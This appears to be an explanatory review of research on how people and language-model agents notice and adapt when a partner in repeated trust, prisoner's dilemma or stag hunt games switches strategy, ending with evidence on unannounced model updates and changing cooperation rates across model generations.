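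5. After seeing the result, both experts update their values.

Suppose the cooperative expert gives red a value of 0.6, the competitive expert gives it −0.2, and δ is 0. Then Δ is 0.4, P is 0.60 and the weighted value is 0.28, so the participant will probably choose red.

The model resembles Bayesian policy reuse with a library of two partner types, but it blends the two responses instead of choosing one. It also defines an expert's "reliability" as the strength of the expert's current preference, not how often the expert has been right. An expert with a strong but mistaken preference can therefore dominate the blend until losses correct that preference.

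Philippe and colleagues compared the two-expert model with alternatives that included simple reinforcement learning, Bayesian learners and a rule of repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss. They found a 98% probability that the two-expert model described more participants than any alternative. Neither expert alone reproduced how participants responded to signs of cooperation. But the two experts did not behave very differently in simulations, where the cooperative expert repeated its last choice 52.1% of the time and the competitive expert 50.8%.

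After an unexpected loss, participants were more likely to repeat their choice if the model classified their partner, an algorithm, as cooperative. Whether the algorithm was actually helping made no such difference. This suggests that people act on the intention they infer, but the researchers fitted the model to the same choices, so some agreement between the model and participants' behavior is expected.

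### What the brain scans add

Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with Δ while participants chose, even when the analysis also included the last result and the partner's latest sign of cooperation. The scans therefore provide some evidence for the controller beyond the choices themselves. However, as Philippe and colleagues acknowledge, the striatal signal could partly reflect participants expecting to win more often with a cooperative partner.

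Other regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, responded more strongly to unexpected results when the model classified the partner as competitive. Previous studies had linked this region to inferring other people's intentions. The researchers found no separate brain regions for the two experts. They argue that none are needed, because both experts use the same learning process, differing only in their assumptions about the partner. The scans are compatible with that view, but they can't show that the brain keeps two sets of values.

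### How closely trust follows a partner's behavior

The card game alternates between a shared reward and a zero-sum contest, so it never poses a social dilemma, but the repeated trust game does. In each round, an investor receives a sum of money and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 30, each gets 15. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets nothing back. The investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount.

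*Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants, all playing as investors. It measured learning as the change from a participant's first investment to their last with the same partner, in standard deviations. The partner's reciprocation rate, the share of the multiplied investment that the partner returned, mattered most. The estimated slope was 2.95, so returning half the money instead of nothing raised the change in trust by about 1.5 standard deviations. Age, gender, region and the number of rounds had no clear effect.

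Prior beliefs mattered in 13 of the studies. Before the game, participants in these studies learned about a partner's morality or trustworthiness, either from information they were given or from experience. The table shows how much trust changes under the fitted model at two reciprocation rates.

| Prior impression | Partner returns 10% | Partner returns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or none | −0.80 | +0.54 |
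| Negative | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Positive | −1.10 | +0.23 |

Participants with a negative impression of their partner changed their investments less in either direction. They may have cut back less with a stingy partner because they had invested little to begin with, but that does not explain why their trust grew less with a generous one. The difference between positive and neutral impressions was not statistically reliable. Belonging to the same social group as the partner had no clear effect on learning, and there were too few studies to judge the effect of friendship.

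When Duncan and colleagues pooled all 68 studies, negative impressions no longer clearly weakened the effect of reciprocation. They also found signs of possible publication bias. Because they compared only the first and last investments, their results don't show how quickly people respond when a partner changes partway through.

### When the change lasts

Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, tested how 693 people responded when a partner's strategy reversed. They used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. In each of 20 rounds, the partner either split 10 points equally with the participant or kept them all. A fair partner split the points 80% of the time and an unfair one 20%, and the partner switched from one to the other after round 10. Participants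 only rated how much the partner wanted to harm them and how much it was acting out of self-interest. They made no choices that affected the partner.

Ratings of harmful intent and self-interest both followed the partner's behavior. The reversal shifted the gap between initially unfair and initially fair partners by 0.93 standard deviations for harmful intent and 1.20 for self-interest. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a paranoia questionnaire gave harm ratings about 0.10 higher throughout and changed them about 0.05 less after the reversal. Their self-interest ratings did not differ in this way. More paranoid participants therefore had slightly more rigid beliefs about harm, but this effect was small compared with the response to the partner. None of the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis.

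Barnby and colleagues also found that more paranoid people tended to attribute changes in the partner's behavior to self-interest and largely kept their beliefs about harm. But the study's model resets beliefs when the reversal happens, so it describes how far people revised their beliefs after the change but not how they noticed it.

In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026) had 168 participants invest with a generous trustee and a selfish one. After 17 rounds with each, the generous trustee began returning only half of what participants had sent, and the selfish one began returning double. According to a learning model fitted to the investments, participants became more certain about the partner that had turned selfish and less certain about the one that had improved. People who had experienced more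 stress in their lives were less certain about both partners but showed the same pattern after the reversal. Nitschke and colleagues analyzed the investments directly only for the rounds before the reversal, so the result is about inferred beliefs rather than how much trust people withdrew.

People responded differently to a smaller change. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2021), 36 adults and 36 adolescents chose in each round whether to keep 5 yuan or share it with a partner, who either reciprocated by giving back 7.5 yuan or gave back nothing. One partner reciprocated 70% of the time and the other 30%, until both moved to 50% after 18 of 36 rounds. Sharing with the partner who got worse hardly changed, falling by 2 percentage points among adults and rising by 3 among adolescents. Sharing with the partner who improved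 rose by 14 points among adults and 16 among adolescents.

Participants did not respond in the most profitable way. Sharing with a partner that reciprocates half the time earns 3.75 yuan on average, less than the 5 yuan from keeping the money, so participants should have stopped sharing with the first partner and had no financial reason to share more with the second. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to faster learning about the initially untrustworthy partner. But no partner kept the same reciprocation rate throughout, so a general tendency to share more over time could also have contributed.

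The change was also much harder to detect than the reversals that Barnby et al. and Nitschke et al. tested. The last column below shows the estimated average number of rounds that an observer who knew the old and new policies would need to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the partner had switched.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in the partner | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues | 31 | Helping or opposing, in blocks of 10 or 13 rounds | 57, from wins alone |
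| Barnby and colleagues | 693 | Fair 80% of the time to 20%, or the reverse | 4 |
| Nitschke and colleagues | 168 | Generous to selfish, or the reverse | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 72 | Reciprocates 70% or 30% of the time, then 50% | 34, if the participant always shares |

Participants in the last experiment had only 18 rounds with each partner after the change, too few even for this observer to detect it. But the two changes were equally hard to detect, so weak evidence does not explain why people responded to only one of them.

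People can also miss a change when they have plenty of evidence. *Sequential Decisions* describes an experiment in which people with brain damage and healthy volunteers played 600 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The computer chose uniformly for the first 200 rounds, played rock half the time for the next 200, and played paper 80% of the time for the last 200. The researchers found no evidence that any group had learned the computer's strategy in the first two phases. If the computer divided its remaining choices evenly, an observer who knew both policies would have needed about 50 rounds to recognize the switch to rock.

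None of these experiments compares a gradual change with an abrupt one. Li and colleagues describe their partners as changing gradually, but each reciprocation rate moved in a single step. Nitschke and colleagues list the abruptness of their reversal as a limitation. A cumulative-sum test would eventually detect a slow decline as the evidence built up, but no study appears to have directly examined whether people do.

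### When the betrayal happens once

When a betrayal is a single lapse, the partner returns to its old policy, and treating the lapse as a lasting switch can end cooperation that would otherwise have recovered. Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026), in *(Re)building Cooperation*, studied this with 318 people who played as trustees in two 15-round trust games. The investor was a program that moved between low, medium and high trust in response to what the participant returned, as human investors had done in earlier data. In round 12 of the first game and round 13 of the second, it sent 2 of 20 available units. In the second game, this was 82% less than in the round before.

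Between the games, half the participants read advice that punishing a low investment could make the investor trust them even less, and that responding kindly might restore trust. The others, the control group, solved anagrams. At the low investment in the second game, the advised group returned a share 13 percentage points higher than the control group, and the difference remained significant for the next two rounds. The proportion of control participants whose returns averaged less than 30% from the low investment onwards rose from 21% in the first game to 37% in the second. In the advised group, it rose from 17% to 20%, which could easily be chance.

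The control group's harsher response may have carried over from the first betrayal, even though participants had been led to expect a different investor. Both groups also rated the second investor less cooperative and trustworthy than the first. But no group played a first game without betrayal, so the experiment can't separate carry-over from tiredness or practice.

The participants then played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with another programmed partner. It played tit-for-tat, except that it always defected in round 4. Participants cooperated less after this defection, and the earlier advice made no detectable difference. The table shows what someone who had cooperated in round 4 could earn afterwards under the experiment's payoffs.

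| Participant's response | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 7 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Keep defecting | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

When people retaliate against a lapse, a tit-for-tat partner copies the retaliation, which can make the lapse look like a lasting switch. The betrayal may not explain the entire drop in cooperation, because cooperation can also decline over time without a defection, and every participant experienced one, so there was no comparison group.

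In *Getting off on the wrong foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) varied when a partner betrayed participants in two repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. The partner defected at the start, after five rounds, after ten, or not at all. Early betrayals were harder to recover from than later ones, according to Ohio State University's *restoring trust harder when it is broken early in relationship*.

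Ordinary belief updating could produce this result. In the earlier example, a cooperator defects 5% of the time, a defector cooperates 5% of the time, and the partner has a 1% chance of switching each round. If both types are equally likely at the start, a defection in the first round raises the probability of facing a defector to 95%. After either five or ten cooperative rounds, one defection raises it only to about 17%. Someone who updates this way is therefore more forgiving of a lapse after a run of cooperation, but slower to respond if the partner has switched for good.

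In Li and colleagues' experiment, people shared more with a partner when it improved, even after 18 poor rounds. The partner's reciprocation rate didn't depend on how it was treated, so participants' distrust could not provoke retaliation as it can in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What scripted partners allow researchers to conclude

With a programmed partner, researchers can fix the moment and size of a change, which they could not do with two people playing freely. But the program may not respond to punishment or forgiveness as a person would. The programmed investor in Guennouni and colleagues' experiment adapted in most rounds, but the participant's response to its preset low investment did not affect its next level of trust. Retaliating in that round therefore did not have the consequence that the advice warned about. The experiment shows that advice can reduce retaliation, but it does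 not show how much trust this restores with a human investor.

Pairs of people also produce patterns that may not appear with a programmed partner. *It takes two* found that adolescents playing with each other increased their investments until about halfway through the game, then cut back as they anticipated defection near the end. In the meta-analysis by Duncan and colleagues, investments likewise grew less, or fell more, in games between people than with programmed partners.

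Many participants do not believe they are playing with a person. Only 22% of those in Guennouni and colleagues' study believed it by the end, and another 22% were unsure. The effect of the advice did not clearly depend on this belief, but among those who believed it, the difference between the groups was smaller and could have been due to chance. In Nitschke and colleagues' study, 25% saw through the deception, but accounting for this did not change the results. Barnby and colleagues largely avoided the problem by matching the partner's decisions afterwards to real participants' choices.

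The stakes were low too. In the card game, a participant who won all ten rounds of a helping block, instead of the usual 60%, would have earned only 40 cents more. Guennouni and colleagues paid an average bonus of £0.71, and Nitschke and colleagues paid everyone 2 euros for the trust game regardless of how they played. Duncan and colleagues found no clear difference between studies that paid for performance and those that did not, but payment schemes varied widely. People might look harder for signs of a switch, or retaliate less readily, if a mistake could cost them a month's wages, but these experiments can't establish whether they would.

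## Language-model agents facing a partner that switches

A language model can play a repeated game without any training on that game. Before each round, a program sends the model the rules, the payoffs and a list of earlier rounds as text, and the model replies with its next action. Its weights stay fixed unless someone changes the model, so it can respond to a partner's switch only by reading the history. The language-model shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues built worked differently, because training changed both players' weights as they interacted.

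A language model can reread every round in its context, whereas a recurrent network has to compress the past into a list of numbers. After a partner switches, the old rounds are still in the context, and nothing marks them as out of date. Suppose a partner in the stag hunt hunts stag for 30 rounds and then hare for 3. A model that weighs all 33 rounds equally would put the chance of stag at 91% and keep hunting stag, while one that uses only the last three would hunt hare.

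The text can also include a warning that partners will change, but some models hardly react to it. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini MoE's rose from 28% to 50%. The comparison is rough because Gao and Raffo told the models that their partners would change but paired them with an agent that had no memory, which may have played differently from the fixed partner.

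### One switch in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested models with a partner that actually switched strategies partway through a prisoner's dilemma game. The partner's strategies came from a set of 240 classical ones, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The table compares their best-performing model, which the main text does not name, with people who also faced one switch.

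| Player | Rounds to recover after the switch | Cooperation after the switch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |

Only ten people took part, and the paper is inconsistent about the result. Singh and colleagues write in the abstract that models rival or surpass people at adapting, which matches the table, but in the introduction they write that the models adapted more slowly than people. They also report that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, although the table shows that the model cooperated more.

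The average payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the cooperation rates. With the game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns at most 3 in a round when it cooperates and 5 when it defects. A player that cooperates 66.8% of the time can therefore average at most 3.66, but the reported average is 4.01. The two columns may cover different rounds.

A fast recovery may not be a good response either. When the partner switched from cooperation to defection, the model's cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues describe recovery as a return to the level of cooperation before the switch. But if the partner now always defects, an agent that returns to that level gives up points it could have earned by defecting. The experiment suggests that the model changed its play soon after a switch, but it can't establish whether models or people adapt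 better.

### Summaries of a partner's character

An agent might cope better if it kept a written description of its partner instead of working from the raw history each time. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After each round, the model rated its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, with a short reason for each rating. This profile became part of the prompt for the next decision. A comparison agent, also Qwen3-8B, reasoned step by step about the same history but wrote no profile.

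The partner followed a script that set how often it chose to cooperate and how often its chosen action succeeded. The researchers call the second trait competence. To test adaptation, they ran 50-round games in which the partner's traits reversed at round 25, for example from cooperative to uncooperative.

The table shows how accurately the agents judged their partner. An F1 score falls with both missed cases and false positives, and is 1 if every judgment is right. The scores without a switch come from separate games in which the partner never changed.

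| Game and trait | No switch, history only | No switch, with profiles | After a switch, history only | After a switch, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Every score was lower after the partner switched policies. Profiles still helped in the prisoner's dilemma, but even there the agents judged their partner poorly. For comparison, random guessing would score 0.5 if half the partners had the trait being judged. In the stag hunt, the profiles made judgments of competence worse and did not improve judgments of cooperation.

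The agents' choices followed the same pattern. After a switch in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with profiles chose the best action more often than agents without them, though they took longer to settle on it than when the partner stayed the same. In the stag hunt, agents with profiles chose the best action less often than those without. Abdurahman and colleagues found that after a cooperative partner turned uncooperative, agents often kept proposing stag for several rounds and cited the partner's earlier behavior as the reason.

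This is partly because the agents had different amounts to gain from a profile. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-8B judged its partner poorly from the history alone, even when the partner didn't switch, so a rather outdated profile could still help. In the stag hunt, it already judged its partner's competence well, and the profile mainly made its judgments slower to change.

The payoffs also affect how much an outdated view of the partner hurts the agent. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner's actions succeed, the agent loses 0 or 2 points by defecting and 0.5 or 10 by cooperating, depending on what the partner does. If the partner's actions fail, the agent loses 5 by defecting and 0.5 by cooperating. The agent should therefore defect with a fully competent partner and cooperate with an incompetent one, whether or not the partner is willing to cooperate. An outdated view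 of the partner's willingness therefore does no harm in this game. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is both willing and competent, so an outdated view of either trait can leave the agent hunting stag alone and scoring 0 instead of the 2 it would have got from hunting hare.

The inertia was partly deliberate, because the instructions told the model to look for dominant patterns and not to react to isolated events. This is useful with an erratic partner. When the partner departed from its usual behavior 15% of the time, agents with profiles scored 0.80 for judging cooperation in the stag hunt, compared with 0.34 for agents without them. The designer faces the familiar trade-off between false alarms and detection delay, but has to set it through the wording of a prompt and can't easily calculate either.

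Abdurahman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving recent rounds more weight, dropping old rounds from the text, or prompting the model to check for changes. Their experiment may have been too short to show a full recovery, since a new profile often took about 25 rounds to become accurate and only 25 remained after the switch.

Another proposal is to save a profile of the partner for later games with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a profile frozen after 25 rounds worked about as well as one the model kept updating. But the partner's traits hadn't changed between the two games, and a frozen profile can't reflect a later switch.

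### Noticing, updating and acting

An agent that keeps hunting stag after its partner has switched to hare may not have registered the partner's recent actions. It may have registered them but still consider the partner a reliable stag hunter. Or it may correctly expect hare and choose stag anyway. In all three cases it plays stag and earns 0 a round, so its actions and payoffs alone don't reveal the cause.

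Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one part of the study, the models played repeated two-action games with a partner that chose each action with fixed probabilities. The researchers asked each model to predict its partner's behavior and trained linear probes to read the same information from the model's internal activity. They call the probes' estimates internal beliefs. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers, so a model's answers can understate the information it has about its partner.

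The models did encode their partners' past actions. In round 15, probes could recover earlier actions from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity. The partner's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover, and the middle ones the hardest. After a switch, the latest actions would come from the new policy, but the first would still be from the old one. Sobotka and colleagues warn that a partner could exploit this pattern by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end, though they did not test such a partner.

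Updating was less reliable. In one prompt, the partner is one of two types. The first plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A should add ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, to the log-odds of the second type, no matter how late it comes. Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

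Updating too little does limited damage with a fixed partner, because the early rounds are already evidence for the right type. It could do more damage after a switch, when the agent has to reverse its belief. If each update is half the size it should be, the reversal takes twice as many rounds of new behavior.

The models also failed to act on the information they had. In about 95% of games, an agent that chose the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model did. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between the payoff from random choice and the best possible payoff. One cause was a bias toward the letter A. When action A was best, Llama 3.1 70B often gave it a probability above 0.9, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Stating the internal belief in the prompt reduced this bias without consistently raising payoffs.

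This measure covers only the next round, so defection would always score best on it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Closing the gap would not by itself help an agent sustain cooperation.

### When reasoning makes a correct belief worse

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model's beliefs sentence by sentence through the long chain of reasoning it writes before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. Its partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured the probabilities the model gave to each type of partner and to each action.

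The model's belief about its partner's type usually stopped changing before its choice of action did. The belief typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning with a constant defector and 88% of the way through with tit-for-tat. The choice of action stopped changing at 98%.

Reasoning helped the model greatly when its partner cooperated unconditionally. The model identified this partner correctly 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% afterwards, and the probability it gave to the most profitable action, defection, rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Its early mistakes about this partner also disappeared as the game went on. With a tit-for-tat partner, correct identification barely improved, from 49% to 51%, and the probability the model gave to the best action, cooperation, fell from 0.71 to 0.35.

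In 94.6% of the rounds with tit-for-tat that ended in a wrong identification, the model had identified the strategy correctly at some earlier point. In one example, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. It then brought up one of its own earlier defections again, and eight sentences later the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen almost to zero.

These mistakes reinforced themselves. As the agent kept defecting, its tit-for-tat partner did too, and the partner's record came to look like that of a constant defector. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed the model only the last ten rounds, so evidence that the partner had once cooperated eventually disappeared. Dropping old rounds is one of the remedies that Abdurahman and colleagues propose. It removes outdated evidence about a partner that has switched, but it can also remove the only evidence that a partner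 is willing to reciprocate.

The error roughly halves the agent's expected payoff in this game. According to the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another. If the agent and a tit-for-tat partner are both defecting and the agent returns to cooperation, it gets 0 in the next round and 3 in every later one, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7), or 7 points. If it keeps defecting, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3.

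All five partners kept the same policy throughout, so the study doesn't measure how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would respond to a switch. The prompt also described the partner as fixed, which gave the model some reason not to revise its beliefs. But an agent with this weakness could mistake the effects of its own defections for a change in its partner.

### Tests with larger models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the parts of their study that don't require access to a model's internal activity with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. In almost all tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs than the models that answered directly. Their updates still became less accurate over a game, though more slowly, and the two models showed little preference for particular letters.

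GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, favored the letter B. When it had two actions to choose from, it nearly always acted on its stated beliefs, and the best response to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the best response would have raised it in 28.1% of games.

Written reasoning therefore seems to reduce several of the weaknesses found in the open models, although the tit-for-tat results are a reason not to assume it helps in every case. These tests also used fixed partners, so how quickly GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would respond to a switch is still unknown, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The poor scores after a switch came from Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, and do not reliably indicate how any of these larger models would perform.

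### Testing a new strategy before adopting it

A language-model agent can also adapt by rewriting its own instructions between games. This is risky when other agents are doing the same, because a revision may seem to work only because the others happened to change at the same time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, propose a method called OASE, which tests each revision before the agent adopts it. Each agent has a set of up to five written rules. In every generation, OASE takes four steps:

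1. The model proposes four revised sets of rules for the agent.
2. Each revised set plays 64 simulated games, and so does the current set. The two face the same random events and the same opponents, which are copies of the other agents saved during the last eight generations.
3. OASE averages the difference in payoff over the 64 pairs.
4. The agent adopts a revision only if this average is at least 0.005. If several qualify, OASE favors larger gains and rules that differ from those of the other agents.

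Using the same conditions for both sets of rules removes much of the luck from the comparison. If X is the payoff from the revised rules and Y the payoff from the current ones, the variance of the average difference over m pairs is

[Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)] / m.

The covariance is positive if both sets tend to do well in the same games. In one test, pairing halved the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of simulated games would give.

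Zhang and colleagues tested OASE with four agents, all running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, over 15 generations. The agents bid against each other in auctions in one game and acted as firms choosing how much to produce in another. In a comparison group, agents revised their rules from experience without testing them first. The table shows averages over 20 runs. Distance is how far the agents' final play was from the game's equilibrium.

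| Game | Revisions per generation, OASE | Revisions per generation, untested | Final distance, OASE | Final distance, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0.78 | 3.98 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Production | 0.73 | 4.00 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

In the auction, OASE mainly kept the agents from drifting away from rules that were already fairly good. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a version of OASE without the acceptance threshold, so they can't tell how much of the benefit came from rejecting weak revisions.

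Neither game tests cooperation. In the production game, all four firms would earn more if they agreed to produce less than the equilibrium amount, but that agreement would score as a failure on the distance measure. OASE also needs copies of the other agents' rules for its simulations, but an agent whose partner belongs to another company would have only a record of that partner's actions.

The archive of old opponents can also delay a response to a real switch. Suppose the other agents permanently change their policies, and a revision would earn 0.02 more than the current rules when paired with the new policies but 0.01 less when paired with the old ones. After one generation, seven of the eight saved copies still follow the old policies, so the estimated gain is (0.02 − 7 × 0.01)/8, or about −0.006, and OASE rejects the revision. The gain reaches 0.005 only when four of the eight copies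 are new. A shorter archive would speed up the response but make the agent more likely to adopt rules that suit only a passing phase.

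## Unannounced model updates as changes of partner

In the experiments on language models described so far, a model that played without training kept the same weights throughout each game, but a company that runs an agent commercially can change it at any time. In an unannounced update, the agent keeps its name and address while its weights, instructions, tools or routing (which model handles a request) change without notice to those who deal with it. Such an update can change how the agent cooperates even if nobody meant it to.

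*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of update. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model, or sends requests to a different one. Both can happen in a single step, although "drift" suggests gradual change.

### How an update differs from other changes

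An agent's behavior can also change because its context has grown, so a model with fixed weights may respond differently after 500 messages than after five. The agent's owner can often distinguish this from a model update by starting a new conversation with the original prompts. If the old behavior returns, the accumulated context was probably responsible; otherwise, something else has changed.

Rath (2026) reports in *Agent Drift* that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as interactions accumulate, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they follow from the simulation's assumptions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call the work an empirical study, although Rath measured no deployed agents. One of Rath's remedies is to clear a drifting agent's context, which would not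 help if its weights had changed.

An update also differs from an ordinary switch in three ways. First, it can change many partners at once. Basing one policy on ten partners, the defense described earlier, offers little protection if all ten run on the same model. However, such a change is easier to detect if the agent pools evidence from all its partners. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, detecting a change took about 5.5 rounds with one partner, and ten identical partners would supply that much evidence in one round.

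Second, the provider may have made the update for an unrelated reason, such as cutting costs. The agent can't reverse the update by retaliating, though the new model may still respond to retaliation during play.

Third, the updated agent may be unable to detect that it has changed. The record of its earlier promises may not show that a different model made them, so asking the agent whether it has changed is not a reliable test.

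### The GPT-4o audit

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports what looks like a large unannounced update. An agent tried different ways of answering questions, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compared its answers in pairs, and the agent gave more weight to the approaches that won. Liu measured how much learning on one kind of task affected what the agent then learned on another, where 0 means no effect.

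Eight runs in May 2026 gave average effects of 1.18 and 1.09 in the two directions. Eight runs in June, with the same protocol and dated version of GPT-4o, all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

A technical fault would explain the zeros at least as well. The agent chose its approaches at random, so separate learning runs should hardly ever end with identical weights. They would if GPT-4o's verdicts never reached the agent and the weights never changed. In another test in the same paper, GPT-4o scored zero for both accuracy and the concentration of the agent's preferences, a result Liu excludes as a data artifact. A concentration of zero means all the weights were equal, as they would be if nothing had updated them.

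Liu also accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary, api2d, instead of directly through OpenAI. On 27 June, ten runs through another intermediary, DMXAPI, again produced strong effects, averaging between 0.95 and 1.25. A silent update could explain this only if OpenAI had reversed it or the intermediaries were supplying different versions. The paper calls a test through DMXAPI an "official API replication", but elsewhere says Liu never attempted one.

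Intermediaries do not always supply the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. This doesn't show that api2d substituted a model, but substitution is another possible explanation for Liu's results. In any case, Liu measured GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, not its willingness to cooperate.

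### Stronger evidence of change under a fixed name

Facchini's evidence is stronger because it comes from a much larger test with identical prompts. Facchini asked a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. The test consisted of 5,400 requests in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later.

The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to 0. The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together (p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. A third run, five weeks after the second, showed no further detectable change.

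The 2025 run did not record the model version the provider reported, so the model has to be identified from the code that made the requests. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted another one.

Claude Fable 5.1 changed more clearly, and in only five weeks. Its average investment gap in favor of founders from elite universities rose from about €37,000 to €71,000, and the increase remained statistically significant after correction. Requests also ran about eleven times faster during most of the second test than at its start, which suggests that the model's running conditions had changed.

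A model's behavior may therefore change even when its weights do not. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a Claude model's bias had halved under the same identifier, while a related component had not changed. A test that reported only total bias could have missed the change.

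Models also disappear. The table shows what happened to the four models in Facchini's first test.

| Model tested in September 2025 | Later availability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dated version | Still available in October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Withdrawn from the service used in the test on 14 May 2026 |

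Sometimes a provider replaces a model but keeps the old name in use. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented this change, but to learn of it, a firm whose agent dealt with a Gemini-based partner would have had to know which model the partner used and check the documentation.

### Cooperation across model generations

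Replacing a model with its successor can greatly change how much the partner cooperates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares successive models in the same product line.

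| Product line | Earliest model | Next model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | – | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

If a firm upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, its agent's defection rate would rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. Affonso writes that the agent would defect 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which belong to different product lines.

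The decline may not extend to OpenAI's larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But that figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because GPT-5.4 and the other frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. The smaller models played both fixed strategies and one another, with five trials of each combination.

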